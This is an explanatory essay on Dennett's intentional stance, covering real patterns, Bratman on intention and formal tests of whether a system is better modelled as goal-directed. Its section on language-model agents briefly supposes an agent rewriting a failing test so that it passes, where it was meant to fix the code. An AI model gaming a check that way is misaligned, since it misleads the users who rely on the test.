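# When treating a machine as having aims predicts what it does

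## Three ways to predict a system: physics, design and aims

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent, one that has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) introduced the method in *Intentional Systems* (1971), reworked it in *True Believers* (1981) and expanded it into a book, *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He set it beside two other methods, prediction from physics and prediction from design, and regarded the choice among them as practical. People routinely take the intentional stance towards one another without noticing. They also take it towards machines, as when a chess player says that the program is after her queen, or an engineer writes that a software agent tried to get round a test.

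"Intentional" here is a technical word meaning "about something", not "on purpose". This sense goes back to the philosopher Franz Brentano, who held that mental states differ from physical ones in being about something. A belief, for example, is always a belief that something is the case. Dennett capitalised the word in 1971 to distinguish the technical meaning from the everyday one. He defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

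### One chess computer, three predictions

Someone playing chess against a computer could try to predict its next move from the physical stance by establishing the exact state of its circuits, accounting for the energy arriving from the keyboard, and applying the laws of physics. Dennett granted that this would work in principle but called it "a pointless and herculean labor", because the number of variables would overwhelm any calculator. However, the physical stance doesn't assume that the machine is in working order, so it is the only stance from which anyone can predict a malfunction. "Nothing will happen, because it isn't plugged in" is a physical-stance prediction, and it is easy to make because the relevant fact is easy to find.

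A player who takes the design stance ignores what the machine is made of and reasons from what its parts are for. If she has the program, she can work out the computer's reply by following the instructions by hand. She can do this at several levels of detail, where the smallest units are transistors and switches, multipliers and dividers, or whole modules that generate strategies and test their consequences. This takes much less work than reasoning from physics. Almost anyone can say when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. But the design stance assumes that everything works as designed, and Dennett observed that predicting what a clock full of liquid helium will do requires going back to physics. The design stance can also be impractical when a system is too complex. Dennett wrote that by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for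 their own designers to predict in this way.

The third way to predict the computer's move is to ask which move would be best. The player needs to know the rules of chess, the goals of the game and have some idea of what information the computer has, but she can ignore the program and the hardware. She assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good. If the program has a flaw in its endgame, it will blunder where a rational player would not, and she won't be able to predict the blunder this way.

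She may also misjudge the computer's goals or information, the position may have no single best move, or she may be too weak a player to find the move the computer will find. This last problem has grown since 1971, because chess programs now beat every human. A human opponent using the intentional stance can rarely predict their exact moves, though she can be nearly certain that they will win.

A person can switch between the stances without contradicting herself. Dennett assigned the intentional stance to the computer's opponent, the design stance to whoever redesigns it and the physical stance to whoever repairs it, and one person can play all three roles. Larghi and Datteri give a more recent example in *Mentalistic stances towards AI systems*. A man asks a smart speaker for Rihanna's "Umbrella" and it plays Bob Dylan's "Visions of Johanna". He might suppose that the speaker believed he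 wanted the Dylan song. He might instead suppose that one component converted his speech into the wrong text, or that the text was right and the search returned the wrong song.

These explanations lead to different expectations. If the speaker had a mistaken belief about what he wanted, telling it what he wants should fix the problem, but a transcription fault is likely to recur whenever he makes the same sounds. Larghi and Datteri doubt that the explanation by components belongs purely to the design stance, because it mentions internal representations, which are about things, and Dennett reserved aboutness for the intentional stance. They concede that the boundary between the two stances needs more work. In practice, people who explain software often mix them.

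### The procedure, followed through one move

*True Believers* gives a recipe for intentional prediction. It also mentions, in passing, a chess position where the recipe can be used to predict whether the computer will capture a knight that the human player has left exposed.

1. **Assume rationality.** The predictor supposes that the computer will pick whichever move best serves its goals, given the information it has. Dennett's advice is to begin with perfect rationality and revise downward as the evidence requires.

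2. **Work out the beliefs it ought to have.** His rule is to attribute all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience has made available. The computer has a record of every move, so the predictor credits it with knowing where each piece stands. She also credits it with the relevant consequences, among them that capturing the knight opens a line of play in which it loses a rook. A false belief needs a special story, such as an error in the stored position.

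3. **Work out the desires it ought to have.** For people the basic list includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. For a chess computer it is checkmate and, as means to that, winning pieces and keeping its own. Players normally value a rook well above a knight.

4. **Derive the action.** Taking the knight would cost more than it gains, so the computer will leave it alone.

The prediction rules out a move without identifying the one the computer will make, which is typical. A chess position usually offers a great many legal moves, but Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. Narrowing the options that far helps an opponent considerably, even if she can't predict the exact move.

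Now suppose the computer takes the knight after all. The predictor can revise the beliefs she attributes to it, saying that it did not look far enough ahead to see the rook fall. She can also revise the desires, saying that its programmers made it value attack above material. She is likely to question its rationality only after trying these revisions. Dennett describes people treating each other in the same order, starting with thoughts such as "he can't have heard" or "he must not know English". Such revisions are legitimate when they yield a new prediction that could also fail. A predictor who makes a new revision after every surprise is no longer predicting. If the lapses in rationality are many but regular, Dennett advises learning the pattern and dropping the assumption of rationality, which amounts to moving to the design stance.

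### Belief, desire, aim and intention

The procedure relies on two notions, belief and desire, and everyday talk about machines adds others. A belief is information that a system uses in choosing what to do. Storing information is not enough. Dennett gives the example of a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but can't use the information in it because he knows no English. A desire is a leaning towards some outcome, and a system's desires may conflict. An aim is an outcome that a system adjusts its behaviour to bring about. The word implies no feeling. A chess program has checkmate as an aim in this sense, because when an opponent blocks one route to it, the program changes its moves to reach it by another.

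Intention is more demanding. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) argues that to intend something is to be committed to it as part of a plan, and that no combination of beliefs and desires amounts to the same thing. Bratman writes that he could rationally desire both to play basketball today and to finish his paper today, knowing that he could not do both, but that it would be irrational to intend both. Intentions have to be consistent with each other and with the agent's beliefs, because their function is to coordinate what the agent does over time. They also prompt further reasoning, as when a runner who intends to be at the track by nine works out how to get there.

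By this standard, a chess program that computes every move afresh from the board may have the aim of keeping its rook but no intentions, since it carries no plan from one move to the next. A program that lists steps, follows them and rejects actions that would disrupt them comes closer to having intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a rival school to Bratman's, inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe, which holds that intending consists in already being under way with the action, rather than in a separate state of mind.

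A person can do something intentionally without having intended to do it. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand. Each has a target, and the machines shut down if he is about to hit both. He knows this and tries to hit each target. If he hits the first through skill, he hits it intentionally. But if he *intended* to hit it, then by symmetry he also intended to hit the second, and it would be irrational to hold two intentions he knew to be incompatible. Since his strategy is not irrational, Bratman concludes that he intended something weaker, perhaps only to try.

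The same difference exists between an intended result and a foreseen side effect. A man runs a marathon knowing that it will wear down his sneakers. He does not intend the wear, and Bratman points to two signs of this: the runner does not reason about how to cause it, and he does not adjust his running to the state of his shoes. Adjusting to it would not prove the intention, since he might be using the wear to measure distance. Yet if the sneakers were a family heirloom and he noticed the damage as he ran, Bratman thinks we would say that he wore them down intentionally. He explains that we also use the word "intentionally" to pick out the actions for which we hold people responsible.

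Moral philosophers put more weight on the distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* contrasts a terror bomber, who kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, with a tactical bomber, who attacks a military target and foresees that civilians will die. Both may kill the same number of people, but if the civilians had left the night before, the tactical bomber would still have reason to fly, while the terror bomber would need another target. We can also test a machine by asking what it would do if the facts were different. When a chess program gives up a pawn to open a line for its rook, losing the pawn is a side effect if the program would have kept the pawn whenever it could open the line just as well without losing it.

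### Being useful, being true and having feelings

Someone who says that a chess computer wants to keep its rook may mean only that this description is useful, because it predicts the computer's moves when no other manageable method does. They may mean that the computer really has this desire, or that it has feelings and losing the rook would distress it. Successful predictions directly support the first claim. The second also requires an account of what it is to have a desire, and the third requires a theory of consciousness.

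In 1971 Dennett claimed only that attributing beliefs and desires to a system is useful for predicting it. He pointed out that his definition does not say intentional systems really have beliefs and desires. The predictions would be the same if we called what we attribute to a computer "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" instead of beliefs. They also don't depend on whether the computer is conscious or has any moral standing. Dennett was similarly cautious about inferring how a system works inside from a successful prediction. If a thousand American mathematicians were asked what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. We could predict the same answer just as safely from any Martians with whom we could converse, so the prediction's success tells us nothing about how a mathematician's brain is built. Attributing beliefs and desires assumes intelligence without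 explaining it. Dennett compared this to taking out a loan, which the theorist has to repay later by finding the mechanism that produces the intelligence.

Ten years later, Dennett went further, arguing in *True Believers* that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Philosophers who think that beliefs require a particular kind of internal state deny that predictive success is enough to make this true. Dennett did not argue that such systems also have feelings. A chess player can win games by assuming that the computer wants to keep its rook, without deciding whether it really has beliefs or feelings.

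### Language-model agents

Most talk of machines having aims is now about systems built around language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Its developers first train it to predict the next fragment of a text, and then usually train it by reward. The model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm changes the values so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Reward is therefore a cause of the model's later behaviour, but that does not mean the behaviour aims at reward, just as a child praised for playing the piano may come to care about the piano rather than the praise.

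A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. The model produces text, and a surrounding program treats some of that text as commands, such as opening a file, running code or sending a message. The program carries out the commands and adds the results to what the model reads next. This loop sometimes runs for hours. Predicting such a system from its physics is hopeless. The design stance helps somewhat, because the developers know what they trained the model to do and what instructions they gave it. But no programmer wrote the network's numerical values one by one, and the values aren't labelled with what each is for. So users often fall back on the intentional stance. If they tell an agent to repair a program with a failing test, they expect it to look for the fault, change the code and run the test again. The agent will leave the test alone if its aim is to repair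 the program, but it may rewrite the test if its aim is to get the test to pass.

Many models also write a chain of thought, which is text produced while working towards an answer or an action. Much of it reads like a person thinking aloud about what they believe and want. Dennett regarded speakers' statements about their own beliefs as the best source on those beliefs, because he argued that evolution would not have preserved a capacity for communication that did not mostly transmit truths. A language model instead learned to write in the first person from text that other people wrote and from training that rewarded certain results, so experiments are needed to establish whether its statements about itself are accurate.

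## What makes an attribution of aims predictively successful

An attribution of aims is a statement that a system wants, seeks, intends or tries to bring something about. Many such attributions yield correct predictions even for objects that nobody regards as agents. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay that applies Dennett's method to language models, gives the example of a hammer. We could credit a hammer with beliefs and desires, but we would learn nothing about it that we didn't already know from what hammers are for. We therefore have to compare an attribution with other ways of making the same predictions, rather than only count how many of its predictions are correct.

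An attribution of aims succeeds when it predicts a system's behaviour better than the best available rival model, or equally well with less effort, and keeps this advantage in changed cases. A rival model predicts the same behaviour without referring to aims, for example from a fixed habit or a design specification. Effort includes collecting the facts and deriving a prediction from them. A changed-case test alters the situation so that the aim and its rivals predict different behaviour. The criterion concerns only prediction, so even a machine that looked up every reply in a vast table could meet it.

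The word "best" matters because almost any attribution predicts better than guessing. A visitor who says the lift wants to go to the fifth floor will predict its next stop better than someone who picks a floor at random, but anyone who sees that button 5 is lit will predict it equally well without mentioning wants. "Available" matters too, because an attribution that predicts better than every current rival may do worse than a rival somebody thinks of later.

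### A lectern, a thermostat and a Martian

Dennett raised the objection that his own view lets us treat a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Such an agent would stay put, and the lectern does. He replied that we already knew the lectern would do nothing, and had tailored its beliefs and desires to fit. The rival model, that furniture stays where people leave it, predicts just as well with fewer assumptions.

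The lectern also fails a changed-case test. If it wanted to be at the centre of the civilised world, it should try to get back after being moved to the car park, but it stays there. Someone could say that it now believes the car park is the centre of the world, but they would have to see where the lectern was before assigning it that belief.

A thermostat is a harder case because it does something. Suppose one set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room falls a degree below that and off when the room rises a degree above it. We can predict what it does from this rule, or by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is too cold. If someone opens a window, we expect the heating to stay on longer either way. If someone holds a lamp beside the sensor, we can predict from the rule that the heating will go off. We can predict the same from the aim if we add that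 the thermostat now believes the room is hot. If someone cuts the wire to the boiler, an agent that wanted warmth might look for another way to get it, but we already know from the thermostat's design that it has no other way.

Attributing an aim to a thermostat never predicts its behavior better than describing its mechanism does. The thermostat does have an aim in a thin sense, since it adjusts the heating to bring about a temperature. Dennett called the attribution a handy crutch for people with little mechanical aptitude, and engineers can predict everything the thermostat does without it.

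Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, turned this into a general requirement, the unity condition. We may explain behaviour by wants and thoughts only when they unite episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. He imagines a sea animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it meets a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so a simple trigger explains the behaviour and a desire for food adds nothing. Another animal may seek food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. Its movements have in common only that each is likely to get it food in the circumstances. Someone could still list a separate trigger for every episode, but the list would grow with each new episode and wouldn't help to predict the next.

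The same reasoning can help decide which aim to attribute. A monkey that gives a warning cry may want its companions to climb a tree, or to believe that a leopard is nearby. Bennett says that to decide between these, we need cases where the cry is unlikely to make them climb but likely to make them act on the news of a leopard in some other way. If the monkey cries out in those cases too, the evidence favours the aim of making them believe a leopard is nearby.

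The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection to Dennett that tests what it means for attributing aims to make prediction easier. He imagined Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict human behaviour particle by particle, down to the closing figure of the Dow Jones index several days ahead. They would not need to treat us as agents, any more than an engineer needs to treat a thermostat as one. It would seem to follow that we have beliefs and desires only from the point of view of observers as limited as ourselves.

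Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see this miss a pattern that supports predictions.

He then imagined a contest between a Martian and an ordinary human. Both watch Mrs Gardner take a telephone call and learn from it that her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour and that she would like him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will stop outside within the hour and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, who makes the same prediction only after calculating, among much else, how the car will brake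 at a junction five miles away and avoid a collision.

Suppose also that the usual wine shop is shut. The human's prediction still stands, because a man who wants wine will try another shop, while the Martian, who predicts from physics, has to redo the calculation for different particles. Attributing aims can't be more accurate than perfect physics, so it succeeds by needing fewer facts and less calculation. The effort saved depends on the predictor, since calculation may be effortless for a Martian, but the difference in the number of facts needed does not. As Dennett put it, we are free to take the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

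### When someone has the whole program

A programmer with a complete listing of a program is in something like the Martian's position, since in principle she can predict it without mentioning beliefs or goals. The artificial-intelligence pioneer McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, gave six reasons why she might mention them anyway:

- The listing doesn't show what state the program is in at a given moment, and what she can find out about that state may be easiest to express as beliefs and goals.
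- A full simulation might be a billion times too slow, or she might not have an adequate description of the program's surroundings.
- Attributing beliefs may let her reach general conclusions that no finite number of simulations could establish.
- The beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the code.
- They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging.
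- The difference between two programs may be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe.

McCarthy regarded all six as consequences of the limits on what people can find out and work out. Most of them concern how much information or calculation a prediction requires.

He also distinguished between whether it is legitimate to ascribe a mental quality to a machine and whether it is useful. He considered an ascription *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* when it helps us understand the machine's structure, its past or future behaviour, or how to repair or improve it. He thought such ascriptions were most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, like thermostats, and most useful for those whose structure we know very incompletely.

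McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to a thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heating is on. He conceded that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and defended them as legitimate partly to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. He saw a modest benefit in them because they stay the same however a thermostat measures temperature. But so does the rule "heat on when cold, off when warm". The thermostat's beliefs are therefore legitimate by McCarthy's standard but do not outperform the best rival model.

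His idea of usefulness is closer to the criterion but broader, because it includes repair. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither did, and the actual problem was that the downstairs controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Each hypothesis directed him to a different part of the system, though an engineer could have listed the same possible faults as bad readings and a jammed valve.

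McCarthy also thought that if two sets of beliefs explain a machine's behavior equally well, we should choose the smaller set. By this rule, we would ascribe no beliefs to a stone or to the lectern.

### Real patterns

The Martian who overlooks the stockbroker's order is supposed to have missed a "real pattern". In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used pictures made of dots to explain what makes a pattern real. Each picture has 900 dots, each black or white. A simple program prints ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to make five black bars. It then adds random errors, a few in some pictures and enough in one to make the bars disappear.

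You could send somebody one of these pictures by reporting every dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question). Or you could send the rule for the bars and a list of the dots that break it. If this second message is shorter, the picture contains a pattern. Dennett took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random when no description of it is shorter than the series itself. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the raw data, whether or not anybody has found that description.

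A pattern with errors can still be real, but the errors make its description longer. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so nine exceptions would add about 90 bits to the rule. If a quarter of the dots broke the rule, listing them one at a time would take more than the 900 bits needed to record every dot, but the most efficient code for errors at that rate would need only about 730. If half of the dots broke it, the rule would save no space. In the noisiest of Dennett's pictures, the rule and its exceptions together take slightly more space, on average, than the raw dots.

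Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts that it will often be wrong. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to do much more calculation. Both do better than chance and get rich, though Jones may get richer because he can place more bets.

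Jones's pattern is less accurate than Brown's but takes less work to use, so the criterion doesn't rank one above the other. Which is preferable depends on how dangerous a mistake would be. Someone playing chess against a machine can tolerate many wrong predictions, but someone deciding whether to give an agent unsupervised access to a company's payment system probably can't.

Dennett gives the example of a chess program running in the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. The game is a grid of cells, each either on or off, and one rule determines every cell's next state from its eight neighbours. Anyone who applies the rule can predict the grid perfectly. In principle, one could build a working computer out of moving clusters of cells and run a chess program on it. A self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take up about ten trillion cells. Someone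 who recognised the chess player could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating the states of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. She would sometimes be wrong, for instance if stray debris broke the computer. Attributing an aim to the program still saves an enormous amount of calculation, even though the rule governing the grid is simple and fully known.

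Being shorter than the raw data is a weak test, because a description can compress all the past data and still fail on the next case. McAllister, a philosopher of science, reads Dennett as testing both a description's economy and whether its pattern projects to new data. Jones and Brown's bets are a test of the second kind, because they must bet before they know the result.

A pattern may also come from the interpretation rather than the system. Someone who could change the meaning of a grid's cells after every step could read a chess game into any grid. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) therefore proposes judging a pattern by how difficult it is to interpret the physical system as having it. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to interpret the system that way.

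### A robot and two doors

We can measure predictive success in the same units. A robot starts each trial in front of two doors, A and B, with a target behind one of them. The target is behind door A for 100 trials, and the robot takes door A every time. The experimenter then puts the target behind door B for 20 more trials. The robot takes door B in 18 of them and door A in two.

Two people wrote down their predictions in advance. The first thinks the robot has a habit of taking door A, and gives A a probability of 0.95 on every trial. The second thinks the robot aims to reach the target, and gives the target's door a probability of 0.9.

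We score each prediction by its surprise, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to what actually happened. The surprise is 1 bit for an outcome with a probability of one half and 2 bits for one with a probability of one quarter. A lower total surprise means better predictions.

On a familiar trial, the habit model's log loss is −log₂ 0.95, or 0.074 bits, and the aim model's is −log₂ 0.9, or 0.152 bits. On a changed trial where the robot takes door B, the habit model's loss is 4.32 bits because it gave that outcome a probability of only 0.05, while the aim model's loss is again 0.152 bits. On each of the two changed trials where the robot takes door A, the habit model's loss is 0.074 bits and the aim model's is 3.32 bits.

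| Model | 100 familiar trials | 20 changed trials | All 120 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit: door A, 0.95 | 7.4 bits | 77.9 bits | 85.3 bits |
| Aim: the target's door, 0.9 | 15.2 bits | 9.4 bits | 24.6 bits |
| No model: either door, 0.5 | 100 bits | 20 bits | 120 bits |

The habit model did better on the familiar trials because it was right every time and assigned higher probabilities to its predictions than the aim model did. Once the target moved, the habit model did far worse than tossing a coin, while the aim model still did well despite two failures. Someone who looked only at the familiar trials would therefore have concluded that the robot had no aim worth mentioning.

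Both models are real patterns by Dennett's standard, since each describes all 120 choices in fewer than 120 bits, ignoring the few bits needed to state the model itself. So an attribution has to beat both the raw data and its best rival.

The totals also depend on the number of trials of each kind. With 1,000 familiar trials instead of 100, the habit model would have the lower total, about 152 bits to 161, but would still be wrong about where the robot goes when the target moves. Reporting the changed cases separately is safer.

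A better rival than the habit model predicts that the robot will usually repeat its last choice, and assigns a probability of 0.95 to whichever door the robot took on the previous trial. If the robot's two visits to door A came straight after the target moved, this repetition model's loss on the changed trials is only 5.7 bits, compared with 9.4 for the aim model. We would expect this pattern from a robot that made two mistakes and then formed a new habit. If the two visits came separately in the middle of the run, the repetition model's loss would be 22.7 bits, and the aim model would predict better.

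The experimenter can tell the two models apart by moving the target at random before every trial. If the robot still reached it nine times in ten, the repetition model would need about 44 bits on average to encode the robot's choices over 20 trials, while the aim model would still need about 9.4. If the target had a lamp on it, she would also have to move the lamp separately, because "go towards the light" would otherwise predict the same choices as the aim model. Researchers have developed more general tests on the same principle.

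### Aims fitted after the fact

Suppose a third observer says that the robot wants whatever is behind the door it chooses. Unlike the other two explanations, this one fits all 120 trials, but it would have fitted them equally well if the robot had chosen the other door each time. Before each trial, the observer can therefore do no better than assign each door a probability of one half. The observer's total loss is 120 bits, the worst of the three.

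Dennett made the same complaint about astrology, whose predictions are often so vague that almost any event can seem to confirm them. Ten years later he added that people have got rich by selling astrology's patterns but not by betting on them.

An explanation can also start out precise and lose its content as people add assumptions to save it. Dennett gives the example of someone who insists that a woman did not believe a gun was loaded. That person must then say that she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, that this was a fantasy, and that the fantasy had some cause. Each addition protects the original claim but needs another to support it. In the dot pictures, this corresponds to a list of exceptions that grows until it is as long as the data.

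A related trick is to invent a new desire for every action. Saying "it wanted to do that" labels what the machine did but doesn't help predict what it will do next. Dennett considers a similar case, in which someone gives each picture a name so that a single letter seems to transmit all 900 dots. This saves nothing, because a system with a name for every possible picture would need names 900 bits long.

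Attributing even an ordinary aim to something does little to predict its behavior unless we know other details about it. A reader's comment on *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* points out that we say both thermostats and people "want" things, but nobody expects a thermostat to make long-term plans. We predict their behavior mostly from the great deal we already know about each of them. We know less about language models, so saying that one "wants" something is less informative than it seems.

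The claim "the assistant wants to help the user" fits an assistant that answers a question, one that asks for more detail, and one that refuses because the answer might do harm. To turn this claim into a prediction, we would have to say beforehand what counts as helping, what the assistant knows, and at least one thing it won't do.

### Readiness to see aims

People readily see aims in moving things, and agree to a surprising extent about what those aims are. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a door. When they asked 34 students to write down what happened, 33 described living beings, mostly people, though two students saw birds. The remaining student kept almost entirely to geometry, though she once called the large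 triangle "he".

Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to interpret the movements as the actions of persons. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar, and half explained the fight between the triangles as two men fighting over a woman. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards, and all but two again saw human actions. But the reversal led them to attribute quite different aims to the same pieces of cardboard, in stories about a prisoner escaping his executioner or parents quarrelling over a child.

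The researchers wrote that they were not studying whether such interpretations were correct. The viewers' stories may have had some predictive value, since the film contained what its makers described as a fight and a chase. To find out, someone would have had to stop the film and ask viewers where the triangle would go next.

Later work shows how little it takes to create the impression. *Life is in motion (through a chick’s eye)* describes an experiment in which darts that pointed towards a dot seemed to interact with it, although they moved in random directions. *Perceived displacement explains wolfpack effect* attributes the impression to subtle motion towards the dot, added up over many darts. Kawabe (2025), in *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings*, found that the position of a shape's eyes could raise people's ratings of how alive it seemed but did not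 make them better at detecting a chase.

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) used a questionnaire to measure how readily people attribute mental states to robots. They showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short scenes featuring the humanoid robot iCub, each told in three photographs. Participants rated each scene on a slider from 0, for a fully mechanical explanation such as calibration, to 100, for a fully mental one such as curiosity.

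The average score was 40.73, slightly on the mechanical side. Scores for individual scenes ranged from 10.07 to 78.16, although the robot was the same in all of them. Of the 89 people who were unfamiliar with robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations on average and 27 towards mental ones. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) presents a later version of the test meant specifically to measure such differences between people.

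These scores don't measure whether the robot had aims or whether attributing aims to it would predict its behavior. The scenes were fictional, and Marchesi and colleagues deliberately wrote the two explanations to be equally plausible, so that nobody would choose one for being more accurate. That was a sensible way to measure people's readiness to attribute aims. To measure accuracy, they would have had to show people the first two photographs of a real sequence and ask them to predict the third.

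People's readiness to attribute aims to a machine can also change while the machine stays the same. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues asked 470 American adults with little or no knowledge of AI to rate language models on 40 mental capacities, including having intentions and working toward a goal. Some first watched a video of less than five minutes that presented the models as machines, tools or companions. The average rating was 3.37 out of 7 in the companion group, compared with 2.80 in the machine group, 2.90 in the tool group and 2.89 among people who saw no video. The companion video changed viewers' opinions of language models without changing how the models would behave.

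## Mathematical tests for whether a system is better modelled as having goals

To decide whether the robot with two doors had an aim, someone had to write down each model by hand and choose its probabilities. Three groups of researchers, all with members at the AI company DeepMind, have developed general procedures for this comparison. They say "goal" instead of "aim", and represent a goal by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that is higher the more the system is assumed to prefer it. They call the probabilities of the system taking each action in each situation its policy.

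### Comparing a goal-seeker with a set of reflexes

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use a record of what a system observed and did at each step to calculate the probability that it is an agent rather than a device. They describe a device with a rule that turns inputs into outputs. They describe an agent with a utility function, and work out which actions would maximise it.

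They don't test one rule against one goal. They take a weighted average over many possible rules and another over many possible goals. Let *D* be the probability that the average over rules gives to the actions in the record, and *A* the probability that the average over goals gives to them. If agents and devices were equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | record) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

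Averaging penalises flexibility, because a family of rules that could fit any behaviour has to spread its probability over all possible behaviours, which leaves little for the one that occurred.

The test's result depends on how much weight each possible rule gets. Ideally, Orseau and his co-authors would average over every rule a computer could follow, halving a rule's weight for each extra bit in its program, but nobody can compute that average. This weighting would also limit how strong the evidence for agency could get, because one of the programs is an interpreter that takes any goal and works out the actions. With it, any agent can be rewritten as a device using a fixed amount of extra code. They therefore suggest weights that also shrink as computation time grows.

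In the experiments, the researchers steered a triangle around a much smaller world, a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Modelled as a device, the triangle's next move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are 24 such combinations and four moves, which makes about 280 trillion possible rules even before allowing for errors. Modelled as an agent, the triangle has the goal of reaching one of the four balloons and takes a best move except when it makes an error. The researchers average over the possible error rates.

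The table gives the total surprisal of the triangle's path under each model, with lower values meaning better predictions. The values are in nats, the unit that results from using natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
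| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours the agent by 6.85 nats, or odds of more than 900 to 1. The roundabout path also favours the agent, because the blue balloon is so hard to reach that a simple reflex would be unlikely to get there. For the path that changes direction, the researchers let the agent switch goals occasionally. An agent with one fixed goal would have scored 92.1, and the device would have scored better.

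On the random path, the formula gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device. But both models did worse than guessing, since giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter results in a total surprise of only 138.6 nats, less than either model's. The formula can't show that neither model predicts the path well, because it has to divide all the probability between agent and device.

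Orseau and colleagues remark that an observer might want to say the wall-following triangle is avoiding walls, but that this description becomes less appealing once someone states the simple rule for turning. They may be right, but this result has a different weakness, which is that all four candidate goals were balloons, so the experiment did not compare the two descriptions.

Even a system that only reacts to its inputs can be easier to describe as an agent. One example is the network in the Go program AlphaGo that proposes a move directly from the position, without searching ahead. "It wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a description of the network as a device, which would have to list a huge number of apparently arbitrary values.

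### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They argue that a test based only on what a system actually does could mistake a rock that happens to fit a pipe for an agent, because the rock is ideal for stopping the water even though it isn't trying to. Their definition excludes the rock, which would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

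Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The experimenter proceeds roughly as follows:

1. **Let the mouse settle into a policy.** Going right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. It should learn to go right.

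2. **Change what its choice does.** The experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse lands on the opposite side 75% of the time. Now going left gets it the cheese with probability 0.70. If it switches to going left, its policy depends on the effects of its actions.

3. **Separate the means from the end.** The experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse is and then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer responds to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

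4. **Remove the effects of its choice.** The experimenter makes the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up, then changes where the cheese usually is. A mouse that chose its direction for the sake of the cheese has no reason to respond. If its policy still changes, something other than the expected result is driving it, perhaps a reflex triggered by the smell.

The full algorithm repeats such comparisons for every pair of variables while holding the rest fixed. It produces a diagram that marks which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under five assumptions. The most demanding is that agents choose the best available policy after each change, which requires them to know about it. The experimenter therefore has to keep each change in place for many trials so that the mouse can learn. Another assumption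 rules out separate agents with a shared goal. If a robot helps a human and both have the same utility function, the algorithm merges them into one agent.

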